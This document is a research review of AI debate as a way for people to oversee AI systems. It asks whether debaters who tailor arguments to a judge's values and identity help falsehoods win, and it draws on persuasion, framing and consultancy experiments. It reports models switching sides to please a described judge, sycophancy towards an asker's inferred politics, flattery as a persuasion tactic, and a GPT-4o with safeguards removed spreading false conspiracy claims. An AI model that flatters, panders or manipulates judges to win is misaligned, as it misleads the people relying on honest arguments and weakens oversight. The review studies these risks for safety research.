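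The donations from this experiment suggest that a model should nearly always use a profile, while the ratings suggest that it never should, because a correct profile gains nothing and a wrong one lowers the rating by 0.4 points. The donations are the better guide, since people were making a decision and not just judging the writing, but the gain was only about a quarter of a cent per post from a ten-cent bonus. The misfitting posts were also wrong about almost everything. A debater who knew that Carl was a Republican veteran and wrongly guessed that he was religious would be making a much smaller mistake, which would probably do less harm to the argument.

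### What a conversation reveals

A model that talks with someone learns about them even if nobody supplies a profile. In the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. Not all of this difference comes from adapting to the person, because conversations also give a model more time and let it make more claims. But even the models without personal data could respond to what people wrote, so the 0.43 points are what the data added beyond that.

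This helps explain why a profile did so little there, but not why it did nothing in the earlier study by Hackenburg and Margetts. Readers in that study received a single message and couldn't reply, so GPT-4 had no way to learn about them except from a profile.

Conversations between people offer some evidence that speakers adapt as they go. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and publicly credit anyone who changes it. They used a model to label which of 19 basic values each comment expressed in exchanges from 2013 to 2015. Similarity between the values in the original post and those in a commenter's first reply did not predict whether the commenter would be credited, but similarity over the whole exchange did. Each additional standard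 deviation of difference between the two people's values was associated with about 32 percent lower odds of success.

Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh take this as a sign that successful commenters gradually bring their arguments closer to what the other person cares about. But they counted the values in both people's comments, so another possible explanation is that people who are being persuaded start to talk like the person persuading them. Successful exchanges were also longer, and the analysis didn't adjust for length.

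A model might also use reactions that people don't put into words. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets talk to a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards its position in 53 percent of those conversations and in 26 percent of the others. The chatbot with the data also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it, and it was blunter and asked fewer questions. The study therefore can't show whether the signals, the instructions or the style made the difference, and its sample was very small.

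Judges in most debate experiments say too little for the debaters to learn much about them, so a description of the judge might help more in a debate than in a conversation. Debaters would learn more from a judge who could ask questions, though models may be slow to seek this information. In the most realistic version of the game by Moore and colleagues, when o3 couldn't see what people knew and wanted, it asked them about it 0.6 times per game, half as often as human persuaders did, and gave them about twice as many facts.

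The newest model in any of these trials is o3, released in April 2025. Later models may well be better at working out what would persuade a particular judge. But their generic arguments have probably improved too, and the gain from tailoring will grow only if tailored arguments have improved more than generic ones.

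## Whether an opponent's reply cancels the advantage

People who read a reframed article saw no rebuttal, and people who talked to a persuasive chatbot had to think of any objections themselves. In a debate, the judge also hears an equally able opponent who wants to win. The opponent can make a rival appeal to the judge's values or explain why the first appeal is irrelevant to the question. Political scientists have studied rival appeals for about two decades, mostly on policy questions.

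### Competing frames in politics

A frame presents an issue in terms of one consideration. For example, a speaker can frame an extremist group's planned rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Early experiments usually gave people one frame at a time and found that their opinions followed it. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that citizens normally hear both sides. They tested the effect of hearing opposing frames with questions about a rally and about government spending. People who heard a single frame often went along with it even when it conflicted with their values, while those who heard both were more likely to choose the position that fitted their existing values.

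In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman also varied how compelling the frames were. For a plan to limit a city's growth, for example, protecting open space was a strong argument in favour and the economic cost was a strong argument against. Two strong frames roughly cancelled each other out. A strong frame beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often, and the weak one sometimes backfired. "Strong" only means that people find the frame compelling, and Chong and Druckman have warned that such frames can rest on exaggeration or lies. A rival appeal therefore cancels the first only if the judge finds it about as compelling, and the honest debater may not have one that is.

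*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis in the *British Journal of Political Science*, combined 138 framing experiments with a total of 64,083 participants. It measured effects by d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. For political attitudes, the average d was 0.41, which puts the middle person in the group that saw the frame at about the 66th percentile of the comparison group. When a competing frame was present, d fell to 0.18, or about the 57th percentile.

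By these figures, competition removes a little over half of a frame's effect, though the experiments with competing frames may have differed from the others in other ways too. By the earlier rough estimate, an unanswered appeal to Carl's values could move him from 35 percent to 43 percent. If a competing appeal removed the same share of that effect, he would reach only 38 percent. The dishonest debater's appeal would lose the same share. The average doesn't show which appeal keeps its effect when one speaker is defending a falsehood, because most political frames are neither true nor false.

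Sniderman and Theriault's result is good news for democracy, since people's views on a rally ought to reflect what they value. It is less welcome on a question of fact, because if rival appeals cancel and Carl falls back on his loyalties, they lead him to the wrong answer. In the earlier worked example, the evidence was worth 0.8 and the pull of his identity 0.5, which gave him a 57 percent chance of choosing the truth after a plain debate. If two equally good appeals remind him of his loyalties and raise that pull to 0.7, his chance drops to 52 percent, so the dishonest debater gains more from tailoring even though the appeals were evenly matched.

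### Four tactics in detective stories

Liu and colleagues have come closest to running a framing experiment inside an AI debate. They used four short mysteries with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a puzzle website had found most suspicious on balance. Both sides retold the facts, made their accusations, and then rebutted each other. The judges saw only the debate, not the original story.

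For each of four stories, the researchers generated one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68. Each altered debate applied one of four tactics to either the true or the false side, and each combination had two versions. The 369 people recruited online each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict.

| Tactic | What the debater did | Shift towards that side, in points | 95 percent interval |
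|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one opening fact as the standard for weighing everything else | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added another reason, with facts to support it | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
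| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

All four shifts favour the side with the tactic, but none is statistically significant on its own, because each tactic had only 72 to 76 judges. Chance could easily produce the differences between the four shifts.

The "verbose" debaters produced the largest shift, but it is also the hardest to call a bias. They offered an additional piece of evidence and explained why it mattered, which gives a judge who knows nothing else about the case some reason to be moved. The jargon and the fallacies are cleaner tests of bias because they left the evidence unchanged.

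The researchers also had six language models judge each altered debate, and kept it only if at least one model switched towards the side using the tactic and none switched away. If a debate failed, they generated it again. This selection is a reasonable way to imitate a trained debater, because training would also keep whatever works on a judge. A debater who tried the same tactics without it would probably gain less.

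More importantly for debate, the opponent never answered the tactics. Liu and colleagues reused the opponent's speeches from the plain debate so that only one thing would change. The opponent therefore couldn't object to the jargon, point out the false dilemma or deal with the extra reason. Its rebuttal addressed a fixed summary of the accusation and ignored the wording. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judges even when the other side has the opportunity to respond, but the 8.6 points measure what a tactic gains when an opponent speaks without mentioning it.

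An experimenter could measure the effect of a reply by adding debates in which the opponent sees the altered speech and responds to it. If the reply halved the shift, from 8.6 points to 4.3, the experiment would need about 2,100 verdicts with the reply and 2,100 without it to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than ten times as many judges as the study had.

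### Why the average hides the difference between the sides

The 8.6 points come from a model with one term for all tactics:

Log-odds that the judge picks side A = α + βX

Side A speaks first, and α is how far judges lean towards it when neither side uses a tactic. X is a signed predictor that equals +1 when side A uses the tactic, −1 when side B does and 0 in a plain debate. Liu and colleagues estimated β at 0.37. Judges picked side A in 66.9 percent of debates where A used a tactic and in 49.7 percent of those where B did. Half of that gap is 8.6 points.

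The model has only one β, so a tactic's estimated effect on the log-odds is the same whether the speaker is defending the truth or a falsehood. If tactics had moved judges by 0.74 when the dishonest debater used them and not at all when the honest debater did, the model would still have given an average of about 0.37. Detecting a larger gain for the dishonest debater would require a second coefficient for the difference between the two effects.

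The appendix has no table that splits the results this way, but its percentages imply two totals from which we can work out the split. Of the 297 judges who saw a tactic, 153 chose correctly and 174 chose the side that used it. When the honest debater used the tactic, a correct verdict was also a verdict for the tactic. When the dishonest debater used it, a correct verdict was a verdict against it. The schedule divided the judges evenly, so suppose that after exclusions 148 saw the honest debater use a tactic and 149 saw the dishonest debater use one. If a and c are the numbers of correct verdicts in these groups, then:

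a + c = 153

a + (149 − c) = 174

This gives a = 89 and c = 64. Judges were right about 60 percent of the time when the honest debater used a tactic, 43 percent when the dishonest debater did, and 51 percent in the plain debates. Moving a few judges from one group to the other barely changes these figures.

Each side therefore gained between 8 and 9 points, and the best estimate of the false side's extra gain is almost exactly zero. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of the two sides, and it supports the view that persuasive technique works equally well for both. But the estimate is very imprecise because there were only 72 judges of plain debates, and the false side could have gained up to about 26 points more or less than the other side.

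These were also not clash cases. Few people care which hotel porter took a briefcase, and the judges, who lived in 35 countries, had no shared politics that bore on the question. Even so, one judge wrote that there wasn't enough evidence against either porter, identified with the more reserved one, and went with a gut feeling. The judge got the verdict wrong, because the reserved porter was the thief. If a shared temperament can sway someone that easily, a shared party might do much more, but a single remark doesn't show how often this happens.

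### The first speaker's advantage

Judges chose the first speaker in 61 percent of all debates, although the second speaker had the last word in every round and should have done well if a reply cancelled whatever came before it. Judges were accurate in 63 percent of the debates that the honest debater opened and 41 percent of the rest. In the plain debates, the gap was wider, at 75 percent against 32. Overall, speaking first was worth about 11 points, compared with 8.6 for the tactics on the same measure.

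Part of this could be due to differences between the stories. The researchers balanced the order across the four stories but not within each one, so the honest debater always went first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the other two. Accuracy might have been higher in the first pair because those cases were easier.

Two other sets of judgments make that less likely. Of the guilty votes on the puzzle website that went to either the culprit or the rival, the culprit received an average of 68 percent in the quarterback and necklace stories and 72 percent in the other two, so readers of the full stories found the two pairs about equally hard. The six language models that judged the plain debates were right 5 times out of 12 when the honest debater spoke first and 8 times out of 12 when it spoke second, the opposite of the human pattern. Speaking first probably helped with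 human judges, but four stories are too few to say by how much.

This suggests that timing matters for a tailored argument. If the dishonest debater speaks first and Carl hears about Washington and his truck before isotopes, the reply may come too late to undo the impression. Even if experimenters balance the speaking order, individual verdicts will still depend on who spoke first.

### Answering an appeal to values

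None of the four tactics depended on who the judge was. Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief, because they thought it hard to manipulate through text alone, although it is the bias that tailoring would exploit most directly. They expect personalization to offer more opportunity for manipulation. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, and the small gains from giving language models personal data are a reason for caution.

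Their results do support the more general inference that a debater can shift verdicts by changing how it argues, even with an opponent present, so it is reasonable to expect that a value appeal could shift them too if the opponent ignores it. The 8.6 points don't show how large that shift would be, because jargon may make a speaker sound expert to almost anyone, while an appeal to patriotism may win over some judges and put off others.

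An opponent can correct a factual error by citing a measurement. But the remark that many people who blame human activity "want Washington to write the rules for your truck" may well be true, so the opponent has to show that it is irrelevant.

The honest debater could reply briefly, "Washington's rules may be bad, and the isotopes would still point to coal, oil and gas." This is 16 words, three more than the remark it answers, and it doesn't ask Carl to change his mind about Washington. Most judges in the detective study failed to identify which side had used a tactic, so an opponent who pointed out an irrelevant appeal would often tell the judge something new.

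But Carl could agree that his truck has nothing to do with the climate and still resist the conclusion. Unlike a correction, which gives him a reason to drop a false belief, an objection about relevance only gives him a reason to disregard a feeling, which he may be unable to do.

The dishonest debater can raise the same objection, by pointing out that Carl can love Wyoming whatever caused it to warm. If both objections work perfectly and take up almost no room, the two appeals have no effect and only the evidence is left, which helps the honest debater. But in the worked example this only returns Carl to the 57 percent he would reach after a plain debate, compared with 69 percent for a neutral judge, because a reply can remove the effect of the opponent's tailoring but not the loyalties Carl already had.

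The honest debater might do better by answering with an appeal to a value that favours looking at the evidence. Carl spent years repairing Army vehicles, so the debater could remind him that a good mechanic reads the gauges before deciding what is wrong, whether or not he likes the answer. The dishonest debater could say this too, but would be inviting Carl to look at evidence that mostly supports the other side. If such an appeal works, it should therefore help the honest debater more. To test that, an experimenter would have to let both sides make the appeal and answer each other, on questions where the judge would prefer the wrong answer.

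## Whether the false side gains more when the truth is unwelcome

When the truth is unwelcome to the judge, the honest debater may start further behind, and tailoring may also help the dishonest debater more. Most of the evidence is about the starting disadvantage. Several teams have recorded people's answers and then tested true and false arguments on them, but the speakers usually knew nothing about their listeners except what the listeners typed. An experiment by Rahman and colleagues is the only one below that also varied whether the debaters knew who the judge was, and its judges were language models. None of the experiments gave the judge's details to only the honest debater in some debates and only the dishonest debater in others.

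Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie studied the role of readers' prior beliefs in persuasion in 2018, before most of this work. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues still complained that researchers had ignored these beliefs when testing whether debate works.

### When only one side speaks

In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, GPT-4o argued for one answer to a claim about COVID-19 over three rounds and replied to the judge's questions. Judges were right 61.4 percent of the time before the sessions and 60.0 percent afterwards. The overall change was small, but separating the judges by their first answer shows a large difference between consultants who argued for the right answer and those who argued for the wrong one.

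| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | All judges who switched | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The right answer | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 50.7% | 60.5% | 39.1% |
| Right | The same right answer | 10.4% | 8.8% | 11.9% |

Consultants who contradicted the judge succeeded 74.7 percent of the time when they were right and 50.7 percent when they were wrong, a gap of 24 points. But judges who started out wrong were also more likely to change their minds without being contradicted. Among judges whose consultant agreed with them, 18.9 percent dropped a wrong answer and 10.4 percent dropped a right one. Subtracting these rates leaves a gain from contradiction of 55.8 points for right consultants and 40.3 for wrong ones, so the truth's advantage falls to 15.5 points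 (95 percent interval about 0 to 31). In log-odds the advantage is 0.36 (95 percent interval about −0.6 to 1.3), so the data are compatible with no advantage.

The sceptics were harder to persuade in either direction, which protected them from wrong consultants. Their accuracy rose from 59.3 to 64.3 percent, while mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4 to 56.0 percent. Distrusting an adviser works quite well if the adviser is wrong half the time.

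These consultants didn't tailor their arguments, because they had no information about the judge. A wrong first answer is also only weak evidence that a judge finds the truth unwelcome. Some of the claims did touch on loyalties, such as one that hydroxychloroquine reliably helps hospital patients. Others were about whether men develop more antibodies than women, or how flight has shaped the immune defences of bats, and a sceptic could change their answer about bats without having to justify it to friends.

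Carro and colleagues found no such advantage for the truth in their own consultancies on scientific and technological developments. Of the 39 judges who started out wrong, 16 switched to the right answer, and of the 41 who started out right, 18 switched to the wrong one. These figures combine consultants who agreed with the judge and those who didn't. With so few judges, the true difference in switching rates could easily be 20 percentage points in either direction.

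Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger experiment, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who was paid for succeeding. On each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Hölbling and colleagues classify the experiment as non-personalized, so it measures persuasion in general.

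People chose Claude's answer 88.6 percent of the time when it was right and 45.7 percent of the time when it was wrong. Many would have chosen the right answer without help, so this doesn't mean that the truth was twice as persuasive. The corresponding accuracies are 88.6 and 54.3 percent, and their midpoint is about 71.5 percent. If people answering alone were right less often than that, Claude changed their accuracy more when it was right than when it was wrong, and if they were right more often, the reverse is true.

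The comparison with human persuaders is closer to our question, because it shows which side benefits more from a better speaker. Replacing a person with Claude added 3.5 percentage points when the persuader argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. Most of that threefold difference arises because people whom a human steered towards the right answer already chose it 85.1 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement. The false side still gains more when the gains are measured in log-odds, at about 0.43 compared with 0.31.

 

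*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also tested a persuader that could lie. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. In the first experiment, average belief started at 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average change in belief in three experiments and the share of the model's main factual claims that were plainly false.

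| Persuader | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% and 11.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% and 4.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% and 4.0% |

When the model could lie, the two sides did about equally well on average, but arguments against the theory produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, they moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent for arguments in favour. This may be partly because someone who starts at 65 can't rise by 40 points.

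The instruction to argue accurately reduced the false side's effect by about three-fifths and the true side's very little. This seems to conflict with the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. A likely reason is that their questions were political, and both sides of such questions usually have plenty of true facts to cite, while few true facts support a false conspiracy theory. Carl's question is somewhere in between, because the dishonest debater can cite the record highs of 1936 without inventing anything.

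Participants also rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative, more collaborative and better at arguing, even though it moved their beliefs no further. Costello and colleagues suggest that it seemed friendlier because people had chosen theories they found partly credible. This could matter more in a debate than in a conversation, because a judge who has to pick a winner may reward the speaker who seems to argue better.

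Someone can be unsure about a theory without having a stake in it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closer to testing people who were committed to an answer. They wrote 30 questions that people tend to find hard, mostly about physics and probability, and had language models argue for right or wrong answers. The truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their first answer. Participants without feedback also couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones. A model that had been wrong in every earlier conversation persuaded them 48 percent of the time, while one that had always been right persuaded them 38 percent of the time.

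The result for confident people is mildly encouraging for an honest debater facing Carl. But a confident mistake about physics usually has an explanation that exposes it, and people can give it up without social consequences. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, and a debater on either side can flatter Carl once it knows what he is proud of.

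Wei and colleagues cite a study by Haein Yeo and colleagues of deceptive arguments, in which persuasion depended on how the argument related to the reader's prior stance and on the reader's knowledge of the topic and involvement in it. This doesn't show that false arguments gain more than true ones from matching the reader's stance, because the persuasiveness of true arguments may depend on that stance just as much.

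### What an opponent changes

Rahman and colleagues used the same model and pool of claims in their debates, where accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Comparing the debates with the consultancies gives a rough idea of how much an opponent weakens each side. When the judge's first answer was wrong, a consultant arguing for the right answer corrected it 74.7 percent of the time, compared with 44.8 percent in debates, where someone also defended the wrong answer. When the judge's first answer was right, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer overturned it 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent in debates.

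The truth therefore lost about 30 points when it faced an opponent, and the falsehood lost about 36 (1.3 and 1.7 in log-odds). The opponent may not account for all of this, because the researchers picked the 51 debate judges from the original 68 for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, and such people may be harder to mislead.

If identity made people resist the truth, we would expect debate to correct fewer mistakes among judges whose general outlook was wrong. The following counts are inferred from the percentages published for Rahman and colleagues' debates and Carro and colleagues' debates.

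| Judges | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream on COVID-19 | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptical on COVID-19 | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) |
| Carro and colleagues: correct general belief | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| Carro and colleagues: false general belief | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

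In both studies, judges with the less accurate outlook corrected their mistakes about as often as the others did. They may have abandoned right answers slightly more often, but there were too few cases to tell. Neither study, then, gives any sign that a less accurate outlook keeps people from listening to an honest debater.

Neither study is a strong test of this idea. Many of the claims the sceptics judged had little to do with their outlook. Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people have weak beliefs, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers, and avoided politically polarized ones because these often lack a verifiable answer. A judge may wrongly believe that nobody has photographed a black hole, but that belief isn't part of a group identity.

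Judges who held a false general belief were much less accurate than those who held a correct one, even when loyalty was not involved. The 45 judges with a false belief were right 20.0 percent of the time before the debate and 44.4 percent afterwards. The 47 with a correct belief went from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. The experiment's well-known result, a rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, comes from these 92 people combined, not all 507 participants.

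Debate helped inform the mistaken judges, but their verdicts may not be a good basis for training a debater. They still chose the false answer more than half the time, so a system that had to choose which side to argue to them would win more often by defending the falsehood, although debate had greatly reduced that incentive.

A judge's confidence may matter more than the judge's camp. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, judges corrected 61.5 percent of the wrong answers they had given with low confidence, 50.0 percent of those given with moderate confidence and 33.3 percent of those given with high confidence. By contrast, Jones and colleagues found that the truth does best among confident people. The two findings can be reconciled, since Jones and colleagues compared true persuasion with false persuasion and had no opponent in the conversation. Confident judges may be more open to an adviser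 who explains their mistake when no opponent is defending it.

The consultancy results point the same way, though the difference could be due to chance. Judges who were confidently wrong corrected themselves in 41.9 percent of consultancies and 33.3 percent of debates, even though many of the consultants were defending the judge's wrong answer. Gilovich's double standard could explain this, because a judge who wants to keep an answer needs only one respectable reason, and in a debate one side is always assigned to provide it.

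Some of the model judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments even became less accurate after the debates. The researchers instructed each model to hold either the correct general belief or the false one, then had it judge the debates. Among judges with the false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7 to 5.6 percent for GPT-5.2. The overall averages imply that accuracy rose from about 86 to 99 percent among GPT-5.2 judges with the correct belief. The same debates therefore widened the gap between the two groups. The debaters couldn't have been pandering to the judges, because they didn't know what the judges believed.

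Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite in consultancies. Accuracy rose from 11 to 21 percent among judges with the false belief and fell from 92 to 75 percent among those with the correct belief. This again fits the idea that a debate gives judges the argument they were looking for. But it doesn't hold for all models, because debate moved mistaken judges towards the truth for the three other proprietary models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest improvement, from 3.5 to 20.2 percent.

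It is also unclear whether these models "believed" anything. Their instructions were to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been balancing two conflicting instructions. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent when it judged without an assigned belief, so it could evidently follow the arguments. A human judge playing a part for an experimenter might behave similarly.

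The GPT-5.2 result suggests that the pull of identity, which the earlier formula treats as fixed, may change during a debate. If an argument for the preferred answer strengthens that pull, the dishonest debater benefits from the judge's identity without knowing what it is. Tailoring would then add less, because any competent argument for the false answer would already produce most of the effect.

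### When the debaters know the judge

Rahman and colleagues' second study comes closest to testing tailoring by both sides. GPT-4o played both the judges and the debaters. Each judge received a persona based on a participant in the human study, with that person's age, sex, politics, religion, income, education and answers to 13 yes-or-no questions about COVID-19. Both debaters saw the persona in some debates, and neither saw it in the others.

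The researchers told the debaters who saw the persona to keep it in mind and "use it to your advantage", and said that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. For Carl, the equivalent would be a page with his party, his religion and his opinions on a dozen points of climate science. Most debaters would know much less about him than that, though it would not directly describe his moral values.

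The judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3 percent of the time when they didn't. As shown earlier, the false side's excess gain is accuracy when neither side tailors minus accuracy when both do, which here is 77.3 − 78.5, or −1.2 points. The estimate slightly favours the honest side, so there is no sign that knowing the persona helped the false side more.

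If each figure comes from about 448 debates, as in the human study, the excess gain could be anywhere from about −7 to +4 points, so an average excess as large as the 7.4 points in the worked example would be unlikely. But that example was a clash case, and Rahman and colleagues did not report clash cases separately. If the truth was unwelcome in a third of the debates, and the false side gained 7.4 points in those and nothing in the rest, the average would be only 2.5 points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

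The two groups of debaters also seem to have differed in their instructions, as well as in what they knew. The published instructions for debaters with a persona include extra rules about evidence, such as deductions for citing the same source repeatedly. Better evidence mostly helps the honest side, so these rules may have made tailoring look less harmful than it is.

The researchers also did not measure how much the debaters used the persona. They did analyse the arguments shown to human judges, whose personas the debaters never saw. Those debaters mostly pointed to conflicting evidence and rarely told stories, built rapport or appealed to empathy. Debaters defending a wrong answer encouraged critical thinking more often than those defending a right one. This is a reason to be cautious about the suggestion that an honest debater should ask Carl to read the gauges, since dishonest debaters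 evidently find such invitations useful too.

If the debaters with personas argued in the same evidence-heavy style, they may have tailored their arguments very little. Small effects would then be unsurprising, like those Hackenburg and colleagues found when they gave models personal data. Knowing the persona might help a debater more if it had been trained to exploit it.

The simulated judges are a bigger problem. Their instructions gave them a person's background and beliefs but also told them to be analytical and objective, and to challenge claims that lacked proper citations. This describes a fact-checker with that person's background more than it describes the person. GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time without a persona and about 8 percentage points more often with one, even though half of the participants whose beliefs it took on were sceptics. The additional instructions about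 evidence may explain this gain better than the personas do.

The personas didn't make the model judge debates more like the people they described, either. The model's verdicts matched the human ones in 66.1 percent of debates with personas and 67.9 percent without them. Two judges who were right 78 and 70 percent of the time, and whose errors were unrelated, would agree in about 61 percent of cases because both are usually right. For sceptics, whose reactions matter most here, agreement fell from 70.4 percent without personas to 64.8 percent with them, though the drop may be due to chance.

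Other researchers have had similar trouble. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) built a persona for each of 391 people from their demographics, personality, familiarity with a topic and initial opinion. After reading three messages about a topic such as universal basic income, the people moved slightly towards more balanced positions on average. Models were poor at reproducing these changes. An experiment on tailoring depends on the ability to reproduce them, because a persona that starts with Carl's opinions is of little use if it doesn't react to arguments as he would.

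Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, which are closer to Carl's question, but only with model judges that had no persona. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced these judges' accuracy, and debate made the results more stable. This supports using debate rather than a single adviser on climate questions, but it doesn't show how identity affects judges, because a judge with no politics has no reason to prefer one answer. Of the claims, 146 were true and 37 were false, so a judge who called everything true would have been right about 80 percent of the time.

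An experimenter could use the COVID-19 personas to separate the clash cases. One of the 13 questions is whether hydroxychloroquine is an effective treatment, and one of the claims is that it consistently helps hospital patients. A judge who answered yes to the question, but not one who answered no, would be in a clash case on that claim. Sorting every debate this way would show whether accuracy fell in the clash cases when both debaters knew the persona.

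With 448 debates in each condition, a third of them clash cases, that comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. Model judges make it practical to run many more debates, but the result would still depend on how well they imitate people. Rahman and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with human judges whose personas the debaters can see.

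## Whether debaters learn to tailor without being told to

Rahman and colleagues told their debaters to use the judge's persona to their advantage. A developer who wanted honest debates wouldn't give that instruction, but might still reward debaters for winning and let them see who the judge was. Debaters might tailor their arguments anyway, either because earlier training inclined them to or because training on verdicts taught them to.

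### Choosing the side the judge prefers

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested whether models are already inclined to tailor. The researchers began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which all four models gave consistent answers. They treated a model's usual answer as its belief.

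The researchers then described to each model a judge who was likely to disagree with it, and asked the model to choose a side to defend before that judge. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who liked vigilante justice. The researchers told the models that the goal was to win, but did not tell them to adapt to the judge. All four models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge (p < 0.0001 for the difference).

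Having an opponent made no consistent difference. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as lone consultants, while the two GPT models switched more often in debates.

These models tailored without being told to, but they did it by changing their answer, which debaters can't do when an experiment assigns their sides. If debaters could choose their sides, two that knew Carl's politics might both tell him that nature caused the warming, leaving nobody to argue for the truth.

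The experiment doesn't show that tailoring helps debaters win, because the judge in the description was fictional. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, with instructions to be objective. Models won more often when they argued for what they believed, so switching sides may well have made them lose more often, though the researchers didn't measure that directly. However, when GPT-5-chat compared a model's arguments with each other, it rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that defending something one doesn't believe may require more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people.

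A simpler explanation for the wins is that the judge and the debaters shared many beliefs. When different pairs of models debated the same question simultaneously, the judge chose the same side 84.5 percent of the time on average. Suppose the debaters agreed with the judge's preferred side on 80 percent of the questions. They would then win 70.7 percent of the time when arguing for their own belief (0.8 × 84.5 + 0.2 × 15.5), even if believing it didn't improve their arguments.

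Model judges seem to have this bias. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that a bare assertion that fitted a judge's training could score higher than a well-made argument against it, even when the judge was instructed to assess only the rhetoric. This bias can't explain GPT-5-chat's ratings, which went the other way. But if it explains the wins, then matching the judge's real leaning is very effective, and the debaters who switched sides had the right strategy but were misinformed about the judge's leaning.

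### What models infer about a person

Models also adapt to people when they haven't been asked to win anything. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Some questions began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The asker stated no opinion, so a model could only guess it from the label. For 30 highly partisan questions, the researchers also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

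| Asker | Questions on which the model answered more like Democrats than Republicans | How often the model thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| No stated identity | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest values among the six models. The Republican label had a much larger effect than the Democratic one, partly because the answers already leaned so far towards the Democrats that they had little room to move.

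The models also predicted that an asker with no stated identity would want the Democratic answer, and mostly identified this person as a researcher or pollster. A debater told nothing about the judge may therefore be writing for an imagined judge quite unlike Carl. If so, some of the gain from describing Carl would come from correcting that guess.

The wording may have exaggerated the effect, because a model could treat "As a conservative Republican" as a request to answer like one. The questions were also about opinions, so agreeing with the asker wasn't necessarily a mistake. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested identity labels and stated opinions separately in 13 models, and found that some were influenced more by the label and others more by the opinion.

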